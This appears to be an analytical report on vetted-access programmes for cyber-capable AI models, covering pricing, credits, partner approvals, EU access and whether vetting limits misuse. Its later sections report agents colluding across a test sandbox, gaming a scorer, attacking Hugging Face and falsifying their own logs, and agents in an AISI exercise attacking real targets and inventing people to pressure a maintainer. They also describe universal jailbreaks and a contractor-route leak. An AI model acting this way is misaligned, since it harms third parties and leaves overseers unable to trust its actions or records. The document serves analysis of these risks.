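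OpenAI charges more for its cyber-permissive models but nothing extra for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's late November rate card for large businesses lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 and $20 with or without Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber at $12.50 and $75. AWS's *Daybreak Red* lists GPT-5.6-Cyber on Amazon Bedrock, where it launched on 12 August, at $13.75 and $82.50, exactly 10% more than OpenAI's price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same 10% surcharge for customers who want a newer model to process their data in a particular region, so the difference is not necessarily profit for Amazon.

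Suppose a company wants to scan 500,000 lines of code averaging 40 characters each. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about four characters of English, which would make the code about 5 million tokens. If Mythos Preview reads everything once and writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning and findings, the scan costs $187.50, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

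| Vetted model | Price (input / output) | Scan | Public model | Price (input / output) | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | $25 / $125 | $187.50 | Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $37.50 |
| Mythos 5, June | $10 / $50 | $75 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $75 |
| Mythos 5.2, November | $8 / $40 | $60 | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $60 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber on Bedrock, August | $13.75 / $82.50 | $110 | GPT-5.6 Sol, November | $4 / $20 | $30 |
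| GPT-6 Cyber, November | $20 / $100 | $150 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $75 |

The comparison with Sol exaggerates OpenAI's usual premium, because $4 and $20 were promotional prices. Real scans also cost more than these figures, since an agent rereads files and tests what it finds. Models also differ in how much they write. CloudZero reports that at maximum effort Fable 5.2 costs roughly twice as much per task as Fable 5.1, although each token is 20% cheaper.

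The price of tokens is unlikely to keep many organisations out. Repeating the scan 100 times with GPT-6 Cyber would cost $15,000. But checking the results takes skilled people, and Tenable spent more than 500 hours testing Mythos Preview.

Biology prices follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's published prices for GPT-Rosalind took effect on 5 October. In November, GPT-6 Rosalind cost $15 and $75 through the API, 50% more than the public GPT-6 Astra. Under the Enterprise rate card, the Research version cost $10 and $50, the same as Astra, in a promotion lasting until at least the end of December. The older Rosalind 5.5 models cost $5 and $25.

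Anthropic dropped the premium after two months, so it probably wasn't using vetting to charge security teams more. OpenAI still charges a premium for Red. The extra money may pay for additional reviews and monitoring, or OpenAI may have found that professional testers will pay it. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing what the models cost to run.

### Credits and cash

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security. It gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. In August, Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers patch flaws, automate scanning, or protect their software against whole classes of attack.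 OpenAI has committed $10 million in API credits as cybersecurity grants.

A volunteer maintainer can spend credits only on the donor's models, but could use cash to pay rent. Credits help most when a project lacks the tools to find flaws. They help much less when it already has more reports than its maintainers can read, a bottleneck Anthropic itself described in June.

The stated value of credits also depends on a price the donor sets. At April's prices, $100 million would have paid for about 530,000 scans like the one above. At June's prices of $10 and $50, the same tokens would have cost $40 million.

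Credits also cost the donor less than their face value. The Indian Express reports that computing and infrastructure came to 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share held for Mythos Preview, $100 million of credits would have cost the company at most about $55 million to provide, and less if the 55% includes training new models. That is still a large gift, but Anthropic gave over 30 times as much in credits as in cash, and the recipients learned to work with its model.

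OpenAI's grants are small compared with the $1 billion that Help Net Security reported it was putting into Daybreak in September. The same caution applies to any part of that sum that OpenAI provides as subsidised access.

### Building a business on approval

Most organisations will never apply for vetted access themselves, so security firms can profit by applying and selling them services and products that use the models. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (10 August 2026) announced an expansion of the company's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Consultancies such as Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC can use Blue or Red in client work. Technology companies, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, can build the models into security products.

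OpenAI does not extend an approved firm's access to the firm's clients. If a hospital hires such a firm to test its network, the firm runs the model, agrees with the hospital on which systems it may attack, and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them. The hospital can benefit without passing OpenAI's checks, but it has to pay the firm's fees.

A security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic for each client service. Anthropic asks for a security contact and a company officer who will sign off on the application, and aims to decide in about a week. It tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. A client can't make up for its tester's missing approval, so an unapproved firm may lose the contract to an approved competitor.

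Several firms have advertised their acceptance. Cycode announced that it had gained the "full dual-use capabilities of Claude". Futurum's *Ridge Security’s Entry into Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* calls approval an emerging "procurement differentiator", something that helps buyers choose between suppliers.

Buyers could easily read too much into a firm's approval. In August, Lagonsin (2026) wrote in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that the security company ArmorCode had gained access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But Anthropic's programme then covered only Opus and Sonnet models, not Mythos. Approval also doesn't mean Anthropic has tested the firm's product, because the review covers who the firm is, how it protects its access and what it plans to do.

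### The charge that withholding is marketing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of this charge two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The credits in Glasswing were also worth $100 million, but Anthropic was giving them away. Altman also argued that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a smaller group.

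He was criticising a competitor for a practice much like OpenAI's own. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users on 14 April, a week before the press reported his remarks. Willison wrote at the time that applying for OpenAI's best security tools did not feel particularly different from Glasswing. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes a TechCrunch headline mocking OpenAI for restricting its own model after "dissing" Anthropic.

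OpenAI's behaviour undermines Altman's standing to make the charge but doesn't refute it, since both companies could be using restrictions as advertising. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argues that selective access gives both companies "the best of both worlds", because it keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and gives the companies a way to make money from those abilities as they consider going public. Within days of the Mythos decision, Fortune (2026) connected it to Anthropic's planned listing. Fortune also noted that Dario Amodei was working at OpenAI when it held back GPT-2, so he had already seen a model attract attention by being withheld.

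A warning can be both true and good for sales. The Lowdown Blog (2026) quotes a commentator who thought Anthropic was right to take Mythos seriously, but that "You can't have this" was also clever marketing, because nothing makes people want a product more than withholding it. Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, mainly in building exploits, which supports taking it seriously but isn't evidence for or against the marketing claim.

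Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company gave up sales. Coding is its main business, and for nine weeks it didn't sell a public version of a model that it said beat every other at a variety of coding tasks. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for access, so there were plenty of willing customers. When Anthropic did release Fable 5, it sent many security and biology requests to a weaker model, which annoyed people who were paying for the stronger one.

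The cost of the delay depends on whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve those customers. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5, which suggests it needed more computing power, so Anthropic may have had little to spare for it in April. If so, the delay cost much less than the length of the queue suggests.

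Anthropic's refusal of customers doesn't settle the question either, because a company would turn most applicants away whether it feared misuse or wanted to look exclusive. Mowshowitz (2026) gives another reason for doubt in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he finds that the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. However, a company may choose different words for investors than for the public.

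The prices and revenue figures show that Anthropic grew quickly without selling Mythos widely, and that it soon stopped charging a premium for the model. They can't show how many sales the company lost by waiting or gained through publicity. Internal forecasts from before April, compared with the orders that followed, would be much better evidence of that.

### Individuals and small firms

People who work alone tend to discover the vetted tier when the public one blocks them. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in the configuration options for Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy and referred him to the verification form. The researcher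 at AppSec Santa was also blocked, but applied and received approval the same afternoon.

The delay can be short for defensive work, but applicants still have to hand over a government ID, and possibly a live selfie, to do work that may be harmless. The price of access depends on the plan. Anthropic includes some Mythos use in its Max and Ultra subscriptions, but people on the cheaper Pro plan have to buy usage credits for it.

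People who work alone can't apply for the offensive tiers, and small firms may struggle to provide the evidence Anthropic requires. A firm with one excellent tester and no accreditation or public credits would probably not qualify, because Anthropic asks for two certified testers. Reviews for Red Team Access are also running late, and a firm that needs the access for its next contract may not be able to wait as a large consultancy can.

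Anthropic has so far refused to approve products that let customers prompt the model. This probably hurts small software companies most, because large vendors have the staff to sell the same work as a managed service in the meantime.

### Europe's wait for Mythos

Glasswing's first members were mostly American, and Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* notes that none was an EU body. IAPP reports that in early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

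On 11 May, OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the company wanted to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities. The next day, Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, warned that Anthropic's decision could leave Europe more exposed to attack and more dependent on American technology.

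Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Glasswing at the end of May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The day after the offer became public, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) repeated a Financial Times report that ENISA and NATO had received access, though ENISA did not yet have it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The 12 June US order against foreign users made the talks harder.

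The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency had waited more than three months after the offer of access, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.1. Neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos Preview in the spring, got the new model.

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI, which gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. But Astra was a public model, so the restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer comparison. OpenAI introduced it on 10 August, and ENISA had received it by 10 September, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. OpenAI was still much faster than Anthropic, although its model had not been under a US order.

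European companies may now find it easier to get access. Anthropic's October rules accept national identity cards, which the United States doesn't issue, so people abroad can presumably apply for Defense Access. But a European grid operator that needs Specialized Access would have to go through a review involving the US government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is available on Bedrock only in Ohio, so organisations that must keep their data in Europe can't use it through Bedrock.

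### Who chooses the defenders

Axios describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "kingmakers". Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to the best models, and these two developers decide who gets it. Some of the largest vendors have benefited, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were launch partners of Glasswing and also take part in OpenAI's partner programme.

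Outsiders could not easily examine the choice of members. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that "opacity is not a security strategy". He supported a controlled release but pointed out that approved organisations become attractive targets, because an attacker who breaks into one might reach the model. He wanted continuous checks on these organisations that outsiders could verify.

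The argument was strongest in the spring, when Glasswing had about 50 members. Since then Google has opened its own programme with more than 650 partners, and Anthropic has published criteria and begun accepting individuals for defensive work. Access also seems to matter less for finding flaws than for building exploits. An unapproved company that mainly wants to check its own source code can use a public model, but an unapproved testing firm is at a real disadvantage against an approved rival.

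Axios suggests watching whether approved users build products that nobody else can match. Advertising that a firm has joined a programme isn't evidence that it has built such a product. A better test would compare how many serious flaws approved and unapproved firms find and fix for similar clients.

Governments can also decide who is left out. In June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to a US government order. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that it had taken the best models away from defenders when no real risk justified doing so. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, added that security companies employ people from all over the world, so a ban based on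 nationality could split their teams.

Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government also approved the partners who received the first preview of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at the administration's request.

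## How well vetted access limits misuse

Vetted access limits misuse only if criminals can't trick the public model into writing a working exploit, approved users neither misuse their access nor let others into their accounts, and no model of similar ability is free to download. None of these conditions held completely in 2025 and 2026. Safeguards slow attackers down, and open models trail by several months, so vetting mostly delays misuse. How much the delay helps depends on how fast defenders repair their software.

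### Tests of the public safeguards

The most serious failure of a safeguard is a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden help with little or no change between requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in every system it tested over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), but finding them had become harder in some cases. The expert time AISI needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours, probably for the same two models. Davies, who works at AISI, also found that a model's general ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, so developers have to work on resistance specifically.

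Cyber safeguards held up less well. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks that the model carries out as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration.

The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before the July release, often within hours. The jailbreaks did not seem to reduce the model's hacking skill. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw at once whether an attempt had triggered it. No criminal would get that help, and an outsider would probably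 need much longer than a few hours, though nobody has published a test that shows how much longer.

OpenAI also ran its own automated search for jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best attack the search found, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym under the safeguards then in place, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% using the same attack, almost exactly its normal score. The stronger safeguards worked better against this attack, but the AISI results show that others existed.

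The system card also reports that OpenAI's monitoring caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber material and 94.8% of high-risk biology material in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The monitor missed about a fifth of the cyber cases, but a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps. If the monitor missed each risky step independently at that rate, three in a row would get through less than 1% of the time. Universal jailbreaks matter so much because a trick that works on one step tends to work on the next, which removes this protection.

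Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the best public record. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff tested it for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. They still hadn't found one by 30 June. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't describe how much the testers could see, so it can't be compared directly with the GPT-5.6 result. Fable also blocked far more harmless work at launch, which makes a filter harder to bypass. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

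The bypass that led to the June export controls was much less serious. Every weaker model that Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. The Amazon bypass would score very low on added ability. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score high on the number of tasks they work for, though perhaps low on ease of discovery.

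A universal jailbreak would also undermine some vetted tiers more than others. Anyone who got fully past Fable's safeguards would have Mythos, since the two differ only in their safeguards. Anyone who got fully past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards would still not have GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI gave extra training, although Sol is already good at building browser exploits without it.

### Leaks and withdrawn approvals

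The best-known leak began on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since that day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information leaked from another company. Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access two weeks later.

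Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the details in these reports.

If the account is right, the group bypassed the vetting process by going through a supplier, so it never had to deceive anyone who was vetting applicants. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because the 40 or so organisations with access probably had thousands of employees who could use the model. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have it. His first point is stronger, because a developer that approves a company is trusting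 every employee the company lets in, and often its contractors too. The user limits and short-lived API keys in Anthropic's October rules address this risk.

No developer is publicly known to have revoked a vetted customer's approval for misuse. This could mean that approved users behave well, that monitoring misses their misuse, or that companies deal with offenders quietly. According to OpenAI's system card, the company can monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to cyber or biology capabilities, or suspend or ban it if its behaviour looks risky. Individuals who do not turn on Advanced Account Security go back to the public tier.

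The only large withdrawal of vetted access on record, under the US order in June, had nothing to do with misuse by customers.

### What identity checks, keys and logs add

Verifying a customer's identity establishes who is responsible for an account, but not what that person intends to do with it. A penetration tester with ten years of clean work can take a bribe, fall out with an employer or decide to sell one exploit on the side, and an identity check won't reveal the change. The check does give the tester a reason not to attack, because investigators who trace an attack to the account can identify its owner. It also makes a ban harder to escape than on a service where anyone can sign up again with a new email address. As in biology, neither effect is likely to deter a state.

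Hardware keys solve the narrower problem of people signing in to accounts that aren't theirs. A thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password still can't sign in without the physical key, and the employee can't easily share the account with a friend in another city. The key doesn't stop its rightful owner from misusing the account, and it doesn't help if malware takes over a computer on which the owner has already signed in.

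Of the three controls, only logs can show a developer what an approved user did. Logs also let the developer connect requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic keeps Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks and block them. But an attacker could find a flaw and use it three months later, when Anthropic would normally have deleted the conversation in which the attacker found it.

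Logs are also harder to interpret in a vetted tier. OpenAI lists repeated attempts to chain exploits, and vulnerability research at scale, as possible signs of misuse on a public account, but both are routine work for a customer with Daybreak Red. The reviewer has to know which systems the customer is allowed to attack, and much of that information is in contracts between the customer and its clients.

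### How far open-weight models trail

These controls don't stop someone who can download an equally good model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2 from June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The open models' own safeguards were barely an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for October, when GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

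Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability tend to be shorter. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of about 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* describes the engineer Sebastian Raschka's analysis, in which most open models were two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi's general score may exaggerate its hacking ability, since Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training, so the cyber estimates are the better guide for vetted access.

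In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would match Mythos in six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI and Google did so earlier on one benchmark. By the start of September, both had models that scored about as well as Mythos 5 on CyberGym. But both companies also vet customers, so their models did not make the restricted abilities available to everyone. The more worrying part of Anthropic's forecast was that some companies might release such models without safeguards against misuse.

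The closest test of that is a joint evaluation of the open model Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and AISI, published in July and updated in August. It used the simulated company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview in the spring.

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete takeovers (of 10 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 |
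| Kimi K3, July | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US models, by August | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

Within four months of Mythos Preview, Kimi K3, a model that anyone could download, had taken over the whole network once. The network had no defenders. Kimi K3 was also much less reliable than Mythos Preview, but a criminal can try again after a failure. The gap was far wider in exploit development. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the strongest US models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none, though its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

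Adding Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months to April suggests that an open model would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or early November. That date is probably too early for exploits, because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in this skill, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump. On the current evidence, Anthropic's range still looks reasonable for open models.

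Running a model costs money even when its weights are free, which adds a little to the delay. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's suggested set-up for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, and that the best open model able to run on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed one. A gang could instead rent access from a hosting company. AISI estimated that one long run against its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus.

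### Why a short lead can be enough

A temporary lead for defenders can have a lasting effect because a repaired flaw stays repaired. Suppose open models will be able to find a flaw in a hospital's software six months from now. If the vendor finds it today, fixes it in one month and gets the hospital to install the update within another two, the flaw will be gone three months before attackers can use those models to find it. If the hospital takes a year to install updates, the flaw will still be there when attackers can find it, despite the vendor's head start.

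The published figures cover finding flaws much better than fixing them. When Anthropic announced on 2 June that Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, it did not say how many the partners had patched. To fix 10,000 flaws by December, the early end of the company's forecast, the software's owners would have had to patch nearly 1,700 a month, or about 830 a month to meet the late end. These rates exclude flaws that old and new partners found after 2 June.

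Some software owners can keep up with the vulnerabilities that AI models find. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mozilla announced on 21 April that it had used Mythos Preview to identify and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla has professional security staff and can send updates to its users automatically. But many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, and industrial equipment can run for years without an update.

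Even at Mozilla, attackers can exploit a flaw after the patch is written. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public in the code but had not yet reached users. The fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so they don't have to find it themselves. An open model that is months behind at discovering flaws can therefore still be dangerous in the days between a fix and an update. A project like Glasswing produces many fixes, and each one shows attackers a flaw if the software's owner publishes it before shipping it to users.

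The case for a short lead is stronger for new code. Partners now use Mythos models to check software before they release it. If vetted defenders always have a better model than attackers, released software will contain fewer flaws that attackers could find. This works only while the gap lasts, and only for defenders with access.

### Incidents without a malicious customer

Customer vetting assumes that the danger comes from the user. But nobody had asked for an attack in the largest incident of 2026, the July break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how it happened.

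OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some agents assigned work to others, and some ran experiments that risked their own success to help the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, some after noting in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Most of them were probably not running a model that customers could use, since Redwood Research attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

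The agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found that they succeeded, always in small ways, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A developer that relies on logs to supervise a permissive agent in a vetted tier therefore has to keep them where the agent can't alter them.

METR was unusually well placed to investigate, but its account has limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's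 own systems, which continued after 13 July.

A similar incident involving a government tester followed two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that it ran 122 times with several models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

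By these figures, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The difference may overstate how much worse Mythos 5 is, because some runs had faulty instructions and later agents reused accounts left by an earlier one. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their targets were real. The incident still shows that a thoroughly trustworthy user can lose control of a permissive model. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before an alert about unusual network traffic exposed it.

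The Stack's *Muse Code released in Beta but Meta accused of obscuring comparison* cites a report that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company's internal systems during testing, after the model was accidentally given internet access. Meta blamed test environments built by its contractor Irregular. Anthropic had disclosed a comparable incident the week before and given the same explanation. Vetting customers would not have caught either failure, because both lay in how the test was set up.

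The remedies are therefore mostly technical. AISI is restricting internet access in its cyber tests and adding monitors that can stop a running agent, and OpenAI promised in August to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work. Vetted customers need such controls too, because a company that uses a Mythos model for authorised attacks is in much the same position as AISI was in July. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires outbound network controls, but Anthropic relies largely on customers' assurances that they are in place.

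## What would distinguish one developer from another

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet users before giving them their strongest help with hacking, so having a vetted tier doesn't distinguish them. A *differentiator* is something a careful developer is much more likely to have than a careless one. "Careful" here means willing to give up sales or time to reduce the risk of serious misuse.

### Why a shared practice says little

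Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a developer with a vetted tier is careful. In an invented example, 95 of 100 careful developers and 80 of 100 less careful ones have a vetted tier. Of the 175 developers with a tier, 95 are careful, so learning that a developer has one raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to 54%.

Suppose only 50% of careful developers and 10% of less careful ones would adopt a practice. In a group with 100 of each, 60 developers would have it, and 50 of those would be careful. Seeing the practice therefore raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to 83%.

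The difference comes from the ratio between the two percentages, called the *likelihood ratio*. It is about 1.2 for the vetted tier and 5 for the rarer practice. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so it would take ten practices like the vetted tier to outweigh the rarer one. It would take more if the practices were not independent, and often they are not, because one law or one large customer can lead a company to adopt several at once.

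A developer's lack of a common practice can be more informative than its presence. In the example, 5 careful developers and 20 less careful ones have no vetted tier, so a developer without one has only a 20% chance of being careful. This inference works only for developers whose models are dangerous enough to need a tier. Most of the eleven developers compared earlier have no tier, and some may lack one because their models are weak at hacking.

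Safety frameworks are already a common practice of this kind, so a reader has to look at what a framework contains.

### Why the cost of a signal matters

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 when a visible choice reveals a hidden quality. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his example. An employer can't see how able applicants are, so it offers a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If that education is sufficiently harder for less able people to get, they settle for the lower wage and only the more able people study. If it were equally easy for everyone, the employer couldn't use education to judge ability.

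A practice distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if it costs the careful ones less than it earns them and would cost the careless ones more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million in extra contracts and that identity checks cost any developer $10 million. Both kinds of developer will introduce the checks. Now suppose that an outside audit of misuse would cost a careful developer $30 million and a careless one $150 million, because the careless one would have to repair much more or lose customers when the auditors published their findings. Only the careful developer would agree to the audit.

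Written principles usually don't distinguish one developer from another. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that ethical commitments can be "completely useless as signals" of how a company will behave, since an insincere company can publish the same words. It recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true.

Costs also come in different forms. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which models signals between states competing over powerful AI, uses four types that fit companies too:

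- *Sunk costs* are gone whatever happens next, like the sales a company loses while it holds back a model.
- *Tying hands* costs nothing unless the company breaks its promise, as with a contract that carries a penalty.
- *Installment costs* keep coming, like the wages of people who review logs.
- *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the company can later recover part of them, for example if an audit attracts customers.

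### Four tests for a differentiator

Together, Bayes' rule and Spence's argument suggest four tests:

- *It varies.* If every developer does it, it can't separate them.
- *Outsiders can check it.* Otherwise a careless developer can simply claim it.
- *It is costly to imitate*, especially for a careless developer.
- *It bears on risk.* Token prices vary and anyone can look them up, but they don't show how a company handles misuse.

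The table compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on nine features that might distinguish them, as of early December 2026. "Not published" means the public pages of the company's cyber programme don't give the information.

| Candidate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public tier withholds | Exploits, penetration tests and searches of compiled software on Fable; most biology research | Exploit creation on Astra, as of its launch | Help with cyber misuse; exact boundary unclear |
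| Delay of a release | Nine weeks between announcing Mythos Preview and releasing Fable 5 | 27 days between the warning about Astra and its release | 13 days between defenders' and public access to Argon |
| Strictness of vetting | Lists accepted proof; US government helps review the top tier | Organisations only for Red; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, with few published criteria | Background checks on organisations; standard of proof not published |
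| Monitoring and data retention | 30 days on Fable and Mythos, with some exemptions | Approval does not include zero data retention; GPT-6 Cyber needs a special set-up with it | Partners must track employees' use; retention period not published |
| Counts | About 200 Glasswing members in June; refusals and revocations not published | 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September; refusals and revocations not published | More than 650 partners in September; refusals and revocations not published |
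| Outside audit of the programme | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Right of appeal | Not published; new application after seven days | Not published | Not published |
| Rules for the developer's own use | 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps with capability research | Safeguards during development for models at or near the Critical level | Some safeguards cover high-risk internal use; those against misuse cover only external use |
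| Commitments if rivals loosen theirs | May weigh rivals' models and safeguards; needs high-level approval if this is a major reason | May adjust safeguards, under three conditions | Earlier pause commitment effectively void, according to outside reviewers |

The developers differ in most rows, but a difference is only the first of the four tests.

| Candidate | Varies | Outsiders can check it | Costly to imitate | Bears on risk |
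|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tier | Yes | Yes | If the filter is precise | Yes |
| Delay | Yes | Length, but not the reason | If the company could have sold the model | Yes |
| Vetting | Yes | Rules, but not decisions | Partly | Yes |
| Monitoring | Partly | Rules, but not practice | If people review the logs | Yes |
| Counts | Not for refusals or revocations | Only with an audit | If audited | If broken down by tier |
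| Audit | No | Yes, once published | Yes | Yes |
| Appeal | No | Yes | No | Slightly |
| Own use | Yes | Only with evaluators inside | Yes | Yes |
| Rivals | Yes | Wording now, conduct later | If breaking the commitment has a price | Yes |

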